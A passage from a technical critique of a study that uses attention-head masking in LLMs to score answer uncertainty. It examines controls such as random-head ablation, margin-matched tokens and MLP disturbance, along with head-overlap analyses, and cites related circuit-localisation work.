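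Kim and colleagues also tried to isolate the source of the knowledge by rerunning the same 5,000 SQuAD questions without their passages. They compared the fragility score with plain confidence using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if withholding answers in order of the score removes errors as fast as possible and 0 if it does no better than withholding them at random. The fragility score's ratio was 0.034 lower than confidence's with the passage (interval for the difference −0.078 to 0.010) and 0.054 lower without it (−0.088 to −0.021). Only the second interval excludes zero, but the deficits are similar and the intervals overlap, so this is weak support for a boundary between the two kinds of question. Removing the passage also made nearly all the answers wrong, so the two runs differ in more than the source of the knowledge.

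### Llama-2-7B on BabiQA

In one combination of model and grounded benchmark, the signal is missing altogether. On BabiQA, masking heads barely changes the predictions of Llama-2-7B, an older open model. Its mean MI is 0.002 nats per token, against 0.025 for Qwen3-8B. Kim and colleagues compare three models, using the AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
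|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MI of correct answers (nats) | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Mean MI of wrong answers (nats) | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| AUROC of the MI-based score | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

In the two Qwen models, wrong answers have a higher mean MI than correct ones. In Llama-2-7B the two means are equal, so its wrong answers are, on average, as robust to masking as its correct ones. The choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain this, because the fragility score did worse than confidence at all four depths tested. Confidence still detects many errors, so the model's output reflects uncertainty that masking the heads does not reveal.

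Kim and colleagues suggest that a mean MI close to zero could serve as a warning that the score will not work for a given model and task, before anyone has checked the answers. They present this as a candidate rule because it rests on a single case that they examined after seeing the results.

Kim and colleagues ran the ablation test only on Qwen3-4B. If the test were repeated on Llama-2-7B, the 200 tokens with the highest MI would still form a "high-MI" group, even if the masks had hardly disturbed most of them. A low flip rate in that group could be compared with the rates for Qwen3-4B only if the experimenter also reported the group's actual MI.

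## Controls: is it these heads, or any disturbance?

The difference in flip rates may not depend on which heads are removed. High-MI tokens may flip simply because their logit margins are small, while low-MI tokens, whose margins are typically at least 4.6, do not flip under the same disturbance. If so, removing other heads or damaging the MLP would flip high-MI tokens about as often, and the fragility is not localised.

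Kim and colleagues ablated only each token's most critical heads, so their results don't rule this out.

### A toy model in which no head is special

An invented model shows how much of the contrast small margins could produce by themselves. Suppose that removing any head shifts a token's margin by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The shifts from different heads are independent, so removing $k$ heads gives a total shift with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$. A prediction with margin $m$ flips if the total shift is below $-m$, which has probability

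$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Margin | 1 head removed | 2 heads | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 36% | 40% | 43% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 24% | 31% | 36% | 40% |
| 4.6 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 12.5% |
| 8.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

With eight heads removed in the toy model, tokens with a margin of 0.5 flip 43% of the time and tokens with a margin of 8 flip 0.2% of the time. The real figures on CoQA were 43% and at most 1%. The toy model thus reproduces the contrast between uncertain and certain tokens even though all its heads are interchangeable. It also reproduces the plateau, because the flip rate approaches 50% as the shifts grow.

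The match for certain tokens depends on their margins, which Kim and colleagues do not report. If every low-MI token had the minimum margin of 4.6, about ten of the 200 would flip with eight heads removed and 25 with sixteen, but no more than two did in either case. The margin would have to be about 9.3 to keep the flip rate at 1% with sixteen heads removed. Tokens from the very bottom of the MI ranking could plausibly have margins that large.

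With a single rival token, the toy model's flip rate never exceeds 50%, so it can't reproduce the 63% seen on TriviaQA. The rate can be higher with more rivals. If three tokens tie and each receives a large independent shift, the original leader stays first only a third of the time, so 67% of predictions flip. The rate can also exceed 50% if removing heads tends to lower the margin. For example, if each removed head lowers it by 0.18 on average, in addition to the random part, removing eight heads flips a prediction with a margin of 0.5 63% of the time. This could mean that the critical heads specifically support the leading token, or that losing any part of the layer's attention output weakens it. Removing random heads would help separate these possibilities.

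The rise in CoQA's flip rate from 16% with one head removed to 33% with two is also too steep for the toy model. If the toy model flips 16% of tokens with one head removed, it flips at most 24% with two, whatever the mix of margins. Sampling error could explain this, since a true rate of 22% for one head would allow 29% for two, and both values lie within the 95% intervals. On BabiQA, the flip rate fell from 42% with eight heads removed to 31% with sixteen, but in the toy model it never falls as more heads are removed. These mismatches count against the simplest version of the rival explanation, but a version with several rival tokens or unequal head effects might fit.

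### Selecting tokens by the disturbance under test

The test is partly circular, because the masks that select the tokens switch off heads in the same layer as the ablation. However, a high MI and a change of top token don't always go together. If only "garden" and "bedroom" can come next, two masked copies that give "garden" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 disagree about the top token but have an MI of only 0.005 nats. Two copies that give it 0.99 and 0.60 agree on the top token but have an MI of 0.14 nats. The masked copies also lack about five heads on average, so a high MI doesn't guarantee that removing one or two heads will change the top token.

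A high MI also doesn't show whether particular heads matter. If all 32 heads in a layer contributed equally to a token's instability, the token's MI would be high, but its criticality scores would differ only by chance, and removing its top two heads would flip it no more often than removing any other two. High-MI tokens would still flip far more often than low-MI tokens. Kim and colleagues' comparison could therefore give the same result whether or not the fragility was localised.

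### Random heads from the same layer

The most direct check is a matched control that removes $k$ random heads from the same layer. On CoQA, removing two critical heads gives a flip rate of 33%. The rate for two random heads would have to be well below that to rule out small margins as the whole explanation.

The random sets should exclude the critical heads. Otherwise, a random set of eight would include the token's top head a quarter of the time, making the two conditions more alike. For $k=1$, the experimenter can test all 31 other heads. For $k=16$, only one control set is possible, because only 16 other heads remain.

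Comparing an ablation with the removal of random heads can change how the result is interpreted. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested how closely a language model's answers follow human accuracy on everyday questions, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. In gemma-4-12b, they identified heads that respond to incidental content, such as whether an object is a painting or a mountain, and heads that respond to the abstract relation, such as north or south. Removing the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human accuracy more than removing random heads did, but removing the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less. Without the random heads, one could have concluded that both kinds matter and that content matters more, and missed that the abstraction-sensitive heads matter less for this match than arbitrary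 heads.

However, Studdiford and Lupyan drew the random heads from the whole model, and the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from depth. The fragility test would avoid this problem by drawing its controls from a single layer.

Choosing one control head by hand can exaggerate the result, even within a single layer. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) used one layer of Gemma 4 31B, with its weights fixed, in a controller for a simulated cube-moving task. One head in that layer had already scored highly for copying in English text and for copying strings of bits. Setting this head to zero lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Setting a control head from the same layer to zero lowered it only to 46.7%, so the chosen head appeared 3.2 times as important.

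Bektursun then removed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn. The chosen head ranked fourth for damage, so a head picked at random would have had a 4/32 (0.125) chance of doing at least as much. The control head ranked 23rd. Removing a head lowered success by 25.9 points on average, so the chosen head was only about twice as damaging as the average head. Repeating the original comparison on controllers trained with five random seeds gave an average ratio of 1.82. The chosen head did more damage every time, but the first ratio of 3.2 was the highest of the five.

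The size of the heads' outputs may also explain part of the difference. When Bektursun used a control head with output-projection weights of similar size, the ratio fell to 1.2, but the chosen head stayed fourth in the layer after a statistical adjustment for this size. In the fragility test, a head could likewise be critical just because it adds a long vector to the residual stream, so removing it disturbs the model more. The experimenter should therefore also compare the critical heads with random heads that add vectors of similar length.

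### How many random sets are enough

A single random set of heads can mislead as badly as a single head. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images and text. They used 12 variants of a common method to select 100 heads that attend to the part of the image a question is about.

Kadir and Sonntag first tested whether these heads can steer the model. They forced the selected heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid, each corresponding to a possible answer. The steering score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. They compared each selection with 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Individual random sets scored from −0.34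 to 0.84, and no selection steered significantly better than its random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set, so luck could have made their selected heads look much better or worse.

For a second test, they blocked the selected heads' attention to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They then subtracted the fall that occurred when the image showed something unrelated. The difference shows whether the model needs those heads. In this test, the controls supported two of the selections, which scored 0.116 and 0.126. The 250 random sets for each averaged close to zero, so the selected sets were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random ones. Larger disturbances did not reproduce the effect. Blocking whole layers, or random sets of 200 or 400 heads, produced scores of at most 0.025.

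The steering result may be partly due to the strength of the intervention, which forces nearly all of a head's attention to the image onto one picture. In a pilot at lower strength, several of the selected sets of heads did seem to steer better than random sets.

The number of random sets limits the statistical evidence too. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected set, the p-value is

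$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets of heads, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to remain significant after a correction for testing 12 selections. With 250 sets, it can be as low as 0.004, which becomes 0.048 after the correction.

Drawing a new random set of heads for each token makes the fragility test less vulnerable to an unlucky draw than using one set throughout, because the average over 200 tokens then covers 200 sets. Several sets per token would be better still and would take little compute. If the model reruns only its top 14 layers, 100 random sets take about as much compute as 39 ordinary passes.

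The experimenter could also test a larger disturbance by removing more random heads than critical ones. If removing eight random heads flips fewer high-MI tokens than removing the two most critical heads, the number of heads removed can't explain the flips.

### Controls on new data

Random heads are a fair comparison only if the experimenter selects the critical heads on one set of data and tests them on another. A head can rank highly partly by luck, and its measured effect then tends to shrink on new data. In the GPT-2 experiment on copying sequences of words, Huang therefore chose the five most important heads on one set of 100 sequences and measured their effects on another.

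On the new sequences, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, for which the average drop was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 random sets matched the layers of the selected heads. Three of the five were in the first layer, for example, so each set included three other heads from that layer. The average drop for these sets was 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 random sets reached 0.412, so luck in the selection can't explain the effect.

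These controls needed no extra runs because they average the effects Huang had already measured by removing each head alone. They don't measure the effect of removing several heads together, which is what the fragility test does, so they would work as a control only for $k=1$.

However, the 300 masked passes that Kim and colleagues used to rank the heads already contain random removals of several heads. At a mask rate of 0.15, about 58 of the passes have exactly four heads off and 16 have exactly eight. The calculation of MI uses the most probable tokens from every pass, so it would be easy to record whether the top token changed. Some of these passes have one or more of the token's critical heads off, and the experimenter would have to exclude them:

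| Heads off | Expected number of passes out of 300 | Passes in which all of the token's top $k$ heads are on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 26 | 22 |
| 4 | 58 | 33 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 |

The existing passes could therefore provide a control for one, two and four heads with almost no extra computation, but they could barely provide one for eight heads and could not provide one for sixteen.

Using the same passes to rank the heads and to count random flips would bias the control. A top-ranked head scores high partly because the passes without it happened to have large divergences. Excluding those passes leaves ones with unusually small divergences, so ablating random heads would appear to flip fewer tokens than it really does. The experimenter can avoid this by ranking the heads on 150 passes and counting flips on the other 150. This would raise the standard error of each criticality score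 from 0.16σ to about 0.23σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the token's divergence, and halve the number of passes in the control. A second batch of 300 passes would avoid both problems.

Selecting the high-MI tokens with one set of masks and testing them with another would also help, since some tokens rank highly because their particular masks happened to be unusually disruptive. The selection would still be circular, which the experimenter could avoid by choosing tokens by entropy or by masking heads in a different layer.

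### Tokens with the same margin

Testing whether small margins explain the contrast between the groups requires low-MI tokens with margins as small as those of the high-MI tokens. A suitable match for a high-MI token with a margin of 0.5 would be a token with a similar margin but a much lower MI. Masking heads would have a large effect only on the prediction for the high-MI token.

Such partners are not among the 200 lowest-MI tokens, which nearly all have large margins. They may also be scarce elsewhere, because MI and entropy have a rank correlation of about 0.9 on CoQA. The experimenter could group all the tokens into narrow bands by margin and compare higher-MI with lower-MI tokens within each band. This would need more text than the first 500 examples, and the difference in MI would be smaller than between the original groups. On TriviaQA, where many names are plausible, the matching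 should also account for how many alternatives score nearly as high as the top token.

Matching margins is not enough, because tokens with the same margin can differ in how sensitive they are to this layer's attention. In the toy model, suppose that each removed head shifts a high-MI token's margin with a standard deviation of 1 and a low-MI token's margin with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both tokens start with a margin of 0.5, removing eight heads flips the first token 43% of the time and the second only about 4%, even though no head matters more than another for either token. The comparison would show that MI measures sensitivity to this layer's attention and not just near-ties, but it would not show that the sensitivity is localised.

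### Disturbing something other than attention

The stronger reading of claim (a) is that attention matters more than the rest of the layer. To test this, the experimenter has to disturb the MLP by an equal amount, because ablating random heads is not enough.

To match the size, one can calculate the vector that the removed heads would have added to the residual stream at each position, then change the MLP's output there by a vector of the same length. The direction also matters. The residual stream in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 2% of its length along any given direction. If later layers respond to a few directions and the heads write in those directions, random noise would do less damage than removing heads, even if the MLP contributed just as much to the prediction. A better control would replace part of the MLP's output with its output on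 another text, or switch off MLP neurons until the change is as long as the change from removing the heads.

Kim and colleagues say this comparison could refute their hypothesis, but they do not report such an experiment. The hypothesis covers the uncertainty signal as well as the flips, so a full test would also compute MI from copies with parts of the MLP switched off and check whether that score detects wrong answers equally well.

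Kim and colleagues suggest that attention brings in information from a supplied text while the MLPs store factual knowledge. If so, disturbing the MLP should have a larger effect on TriviaQA than on the grounded benchmarks. Equal effects on all four benchmarks would be evidence against this explanation, but only for the layer tested.

### Combining the controls

The strongest design combines random heads with margin-matched tokens. The experimenter removes either the critical heads or random heads from the same layer, and does so for both high-MI tokens and low-MI tokens with matching margins. The following flip rates for two heads are invented, except that 33% is the measured rate for the high-MI tokens on CoQA:

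| Explanation | High-MI, critical heads | High-MI, random heads | Matched low-MI, critical heads | Matched low-MI, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the margin matters | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| High-MI tokens are sensitive to any heads in the layer | 33% | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| A few heads matter for any close contest | 33% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| A few heads matter especially for high-MI tokens | 33% | 10% | 8% | 8% |

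Kim and colleagues measured only the first of these four rates. They also removed critical heads from low-MI tokens, but those tokens had much larger margins, so the result doesn't belong in the third column.

The gap between the effects of ablating critical and random heads among the high-MI tokens shows whether the ranking finds heads that matter. Subtracting the same gap among the low-MI tokens shows whether the model depends on the critical heads more for high-MI tokens. In the last row, the difference is $(33-10)-(8-8)$, or 23 percentage points. In the third row it is zero, even though the critical heads matter a lot. With 200 tokens in each group, the standard error would be about five points if the results were independent, and larger if many tokens came from the same story.

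The second comparison is harder to pass. Huang tested whether the five GPT-2 heads mattered specifically for copying, and found that removing them lowered the log-probability on the copying task by 0.139 nats more than on an arithmetic task. For random heads, the average difference was 0.011 nats, but it varied so much that 7.8% of random sets would be expected to show a difference at least as large as the five heads did. In a planned repeat with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference for the five heads fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The five heads clearly mattered more for copying than other heads did, but the evidence that they mattered specifically for copying was not robust. On the smaller DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass this test.

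The result on GPT-2 may be weak because four of the five heads are in the first two layers. Bair and colleagues found a few heads in the early layers of a larger model whose removal harms performance on many unrelated tasks. Huang also tested only zero ablation, which could have disrupted the model without removing information specific to either task.

Removing critical heads can cause clearly more flips than removing random heads even when no small group of heads stands apart from the rest. Suppose each head in the toy model instead has a fixed effect on a token's margin, drawn once from the same normal distribution, so that the effects form a bell curve with no separate group of critical heads. For a token with a margin of 0.5, removing the head with the largest effect causes a flip about 50% of the time, because that effect is nearly always big enough and is equally likely to raise or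 lower the margin. Removing a random head causes a flip 31% of the time. With eight heads removed, the rates are about 46% for the heads with the largest effects and 43% for random heads. Some gap will therefore appear whenever heads differ at all, and it may nearly vanish by eight heads. Evidence that a few heads stand apart would have to be a gap at one or two heads that is larger than a bell curve of head effects would produce.

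## How many heads carry the dependence, and whether they are the same ones

Random-head controls would show whether a token's top-ranked heads matter more than others. They would not show how many heads matter (part of claim (b)) or whether the same heads matter for different tokens (claim (c)). Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly each token's criticality is spread over the layer, but did not report how often different tokens share their top heads.

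### An effective number of heads

Their measure is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to describe how far a few firms dominate a market. For each token, Kim and colleagues set negative criticality scores to zero and divide each remaining score by their total. This gives every head a share $w_h$ of the token's criticality. The index is the sum of the squared shares, and its inverse is an effective number of heads:

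$$w_h = \frac{\max(\hat\beta_h, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\hat\beta_j, 0)}, \qquad \mathrm{HHI} = \sum_h w_h^2, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{HHI}}$$

Squaring gives large shares more weight, so one dominant head brings the effective number close to 1 even if several others have small positive scores. Three invented profiles illustrate this:

| Shares of the token's criticality | Herfindahl index | Effective number of heads |
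|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the rest zero | 0.655 | 1.5 |
| Ten heads with 0.10 each, the rest zero | 0.100 | 10 |
| All 32 heads with 1/32 each | 0.031 | 32 |

On high-MI tokens, Kim and colleagues found an effective number of heads of 9.7 on CoQA, 9.1 on SQuAD, 9.6 on BabiQA and 9.6 on TriviaQA. They conclude that an uncertain token typically depends on roughly ten heads, not on a small group. This is in tension with their other conclusion, that a few identifiable heads are responsible for the fragility.

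### What noise alone would give

The effective number is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if the scores contained only noise. Kim and colleagues do not publish that figure, so the estimate below is not theirs. Suppose the 32 scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. After the negative scores are set to zero, the average score is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average squared score is $s^2/2$. The effective number is the squared sum of the scores divided by the sum of their squares, so it is roughly

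$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\left(32\, s/\sqrt{2\pi}\right)^2}{32\, s^2/2} = \frac{32}{\pi} \approx 10.2$$

If the scores were normally distributed noise, about 16 of the 32 heads would score positive by chance, and the differences among those 16 would reduce the effective number to about ten. The published values of 9.1 to 9.7 are only slightly lower. Real noise is probably less even than normal noise, because a few very large divergences can dominate a head's average. This would lower the chance value and bring it still closer to the published values.

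A raw count of about ten is therefore poor evidence that ten heads matter. It does make one possibility unlikely, though. Suppose that a few equally critical heads account for all the variation in a token's divergence, that their effects add, and that the other heads' scores are noise. With 300 masked passes, the effective number would come out as follows:

| Heads that matter | Effective number of heads |
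|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 12.6 |

If most high-MI tokens depended on one or two heads in this way, the average would be around three or four, not nine or ten. A minority of them still could. If a fifth of high-MI tokens had an effective number of 4.2 and the rest averaged 10.8, the overall average would be 9.5. This mix would fit the flip rates, since removing two heads flipped between a fifth and a third of the high-MI tokens. But the same average would also fit a layer in which about seven heads matter for every token, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases.

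### Correcting for the noise

Kim and colleagues correct for noise by shuffling. For each token, they randomly reassign the 300 divergences to the 300 masks, which breaks any link between a head and the size of the divergence, and recompute the index. They repeat this 1,000 times and express the real index as a standardised score:

$$z_t = \frac{\mathrm{HHI}_t - \text{mean of the shuffled indices}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled indices}}$$

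A score near zero means the profile is no more concentrated than expected by chance. Under the normal approximation above, the shuffled indices would average about 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.022. A token that depends on two heads, with an effective number of 4.2 (an index of 0.24), would score about 6. A token with an effective number of 9.5 would score about 0.2.

Kim and colleagues then correlated this score with each token's MI and, for comparison, with the entropy of its ordinary prediction. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals:

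| Benchmark | Correlation of concentration with MI | Correlation of concentration with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.00) |
| SQuAD | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.17) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| BabiQA | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) |
| TriviaQA | −0.10 (−0.14 to −0.05) | −0.19 (−0.23 to −0.14) |

Tokens with higher MI tend to have slightly more concentrated profiles on the grounded benchmarks and slightly less concentrated profiles on TriviaQA. The signs match the difference Kim and colleagues predicted between grounded and parametric questions, but the correlations are weak. If 0.14 were an ordinary linear correlation, MI would account for about 2% of the variation in concentration.

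The correlations also don't measure the average level of concentration, which is what claim (b) is about. Adding 5 to every token's score would leave all the correlations unchanged, so they are compatible with uncertain tokens depending on two heads or on twenty. The average standardised score of the high-MI tokens, or the share of them that score above 3, would be direct evidence about claim (b), but Kim and colleagues report neither.

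The correlations also don't connect concentration to flips. TriviaQA is the only benchmark where high MI goes with less concentration, yet its high-MI tokens flip most often when two or more heads are removed. The existing data could test the connection by comparing tokens with the same margin. If some tokens flip because they depend on one or two heads, those that flip after losing one or two should have higher standardised scores than those that don't. If the scores are similar, the flips probably come from small margins.

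Concentration also depends on the layer. On CoQA, its correlation with MI rises from 0.09 at the layer used for the ablation to 0.44 four layers from the top, where Kim and colleagues say that criticality is concentrated on fewer heads. Fragility might be easier to localise at this higher layer, which is about 90% of the way up the model, but masking heads there was a worse way to detect wrong answers. The prediction rejection ratio of the plain MI score on CoQA was 0.29 at 90% depth, compared with 0.46 at 60%. Kim and colleagues ran the ablation only at the lower layer.

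The main evidence for claim (b) is therefore still the flips at one and two heads. The concentration results neither confirm nor rule out that a minority of tokens depend on so few heads.

### Testing whether tokens share their heads

The published results can't settle claim (c), because Kim and colleagues rank the heads of a single layer separately for each token and do not say which heads rank highest. The 300 masked passes already provide the data for an overlap analysis of that layer.

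The simplest version takes each high-MI token's top two heads and counts how many of the 200 lists include each head. If the lists were random, a head would appear on 12.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, and the most frequent of the 32 heads would appear on about 20. A head that appeared on 60 lists would be a good candidate for a shared head. A second measure compares pairs of lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of two heads have an average index of 0.04, while two random lists of eight share two heads on average and have an index of about 0.15.

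Tokens from the same answer share the same random masks, so a head with an inflated score for one token is likely to have an inflated score for nearby tokens too. The experimenter should therefore compare only tokens from different answers, preferably from different stories.

Noise can also hide overlap. If a token's ranking is unreliable, its list will differ from other tokens' lists even if they all depend on the same heads. Splitting the 300 passes into halves and ranking the heads separately in each would give two lists per token. The overlap between those two lists is the most we could expect between different tokens. If a token's two lists share only half their heads, then two different tokens whose lists also share half agree as well as the data allow.

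Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that differences between circuits can be misleading. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together reproduce a behaviour, in this case continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied only how common those tokens were in the training data. An automated search on five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but the connections found only for one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. Their tests did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

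Low overlap between two tokens' lists is therefore not enough to reject claim (c). A more direct test is to ablate one token's top heads while the model predicts another token. If ablating the heads on other tokens' lists causes nearly as many flips as ablating those on a token's own, the lists are interchangeable, whatever their overlap. The answer may also lie between (b) and (c). Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the circuits for individual prompts of the indirect-object task fell into families. Fragile tokens could divide in the same way, with one group of heads for names and another for places.

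High overlap also needs checking, because some components matter for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani measured how consistently the same components recur across a task's examples and how specific they are to that task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of the model's components, counting attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the examples. The circuit included a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual example with one attribution method and 78.4% with another. Removing the shared components generally did more damage than removing the same number and type of components at random, although the difference was small for Boolean logic.

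The components were not specific to their tasks, although this result looks like what claim (c) requires. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits, or 5.4 points more with the second method. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons were more task-specific but shared few neurons. Removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 or 26.8 points more damage than removing another task's, but the shared neurons made up only about 4% of those selected for a typical example.

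Li and Subramani's experiments test capabilities, since they measure task accuracy and do not separate uncertain predictions from certain ones. Their circuits also contain many MLP blocks, so the figures may not hold for heads alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six task circuits from the first method all shared 17 components, only three of which were heads. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt.

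The same check applies to fragility. If one head appears on 150 of the 200 high-MI lists and also on 150 of the 200 low-MI lists, it probably always affects the output, perhaps because it adds a long vector to the residual stream. It would count as a shared source of fragility only if it appeared on many more high-MI lists than low-MI lists. Low-MI scores are tiny and easily distorted by rounding, so low-MI tokens with moderate margins would make a better comparison group than those at the bottom of the ranking.

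### Five heads behind arithmetic

The clearest evidence that a few fixed heads can matter across many inputs comes from the work of Bair and colleagues on capabilities. Their search also begins with random masks, but it looks for heads that matter to a whole benchmark rather than to one token. The method comes from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero:

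1. Choose a random set of heads across the whole model and set their outputs to zero. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, each set contained about 2% of the 1,024 heads.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on 100 problems.
3. Repeat with other sets, balanced so that each head is off about equally often. One hundred sets were enough, so each head was off only about twice.
4. Estimate the effect of every head at once with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small effects to exactly zero.
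5. Select the five heads with the most negative estimates, which are those whose removal lowers accuracy most.

With $y_i$ for the accuracy in run $i$, $\Phi_{ij} = 1$ if head $j$ was off in that run, and $M$ runs in total, Lasso finds the effects $x_j$ and the baseline $\beta_0$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

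The second term penalises every non-zero effect, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add. Kim and colleagues' ranking does not require the first assumption, because it compares the passes with and without each head.

Zeroing the five heads that the search chose on GSM8K lowered accuracy by about 41 points on that benchmark and 60 points on the separate arithmetic benchmark. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and left arithmetic accuracy almost unchanged. Removing five heads chosen on the arithmetic benchmark lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points, and two of those heads were also among the five chosen on GSM8K.

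Those two heads account for most of the dependence, and removing them alone lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points. Earlier research had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The rest of the list was much less stable. Bair and colleagues compared the list with the ranking from removing each head separately, and 100 random sets recovered on average half of that ranking's top two heads but only a third of its top five. They explain that the remaining heads matter too little for two methods to agree on them. Lists of heads for different fragile tokens could disagree for the same reason, which is an argument for comparing only the top one or two heads.

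Bair and colleagues found that the heads are specific to mathematics, which seems to contradict Li and Subramani, but the two groups removed different components. Bair and colleagues excluded heads whose removal harms many unrelated tasks and removed only five of the rest. Li and Subramani built their circuits from roughly 20 to 120 selected components, including MLP blocks. A model can have both a few specialised heads and a larger set of components that every task needs.

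None of this establishes shared fragility, because accuracy can fall when the model gets confident steps wrong, and Bair and colleagues did not look at whether uncertain tokens were affected more. But their method would adapt well to testing this. An experimenter could replace accuracy with the share of high-MI tokens that flip, then use the regression to search all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, instead of one, for heads that affect many fragile tokens. A second regression on margin-matched low-MI tokens would show whether the same heads matter for those tokens too.

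### Model families

A result about shared heads in one model may not carry over to another. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values. He removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to a task:

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
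|---|---|---|
| Identifying the indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | (cannot do the task), 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, because removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each set serves six of a layer's 12 query heads, so removing it is a much larger disturbance than removing one of the 16 heads in a layer of Pythia-1.4B. The two columns are therefore counts of different things. The families also differ in training data and methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without grouped-query attention, could isolate its effect.

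The location of the Qwen heads is another reason for caution. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for factual recall are in the first layer. In the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Bair and colleagues found a first-layer head whose removal lowered mathematics scores by 40.5 points and code scores by 43.5. Venkatesh's single bottleneck may therefore be a component that the model needs for almost any text. Some of his figures are also uncertain. For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, he reports one removal in his table but eight in his text. He also attributes the same 97.2% fall in accuracy both to removing one shared head and to removing the whole first layer.

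Other comparisons also found differences between model families, whatever the cause. Bhardia et al. (2026) found that in Qwen models a few localised heads write the signal that a task requires, while in other families the information emerges much earlier and is spread over many components. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied one procedure for finding critical heads to four tasks in three models with about a billion parameters each. It worked in all three models but identified different circuits.

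All three comparisons concern capabilities, but they matter here because Kim and colleagues ran the ablation on a Qwen model, and Bhardia et al. and Venkatesh found the most concentrated circuits in the Qwen family. In other families, the dependence of fragile tokens might be spread across more heads. Llama-2-7B is the only one of Kim and colleagues' four models without grouped-query attention, and the only one whose BabiQA predictions barely respond to masking. Architecture alone probably doesn't explain that, since the uncertainty score works about as well on CoQA for Llama-2-7B as for the other models, and the masks leave the shared keys and values in place.

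### Heads behind unwanted changes of answer

Of these searches for shared heads, only one concerns a form of fragility. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) studied cases where a model answers correctly and then abandons its answer when questioned. They hid a fact in a long text and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about it. When the model answered correctly, they asked whether it was sure and told it to answer "yes" or "no". It confirmed its answer 67.5% of the time.

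They then looked for heads that attended strongly to the words "yes" or "no" in cases where the model wrongly changed its mind. They chose the heads using 27 facts and tested them on 400 prompts built from five new ones:

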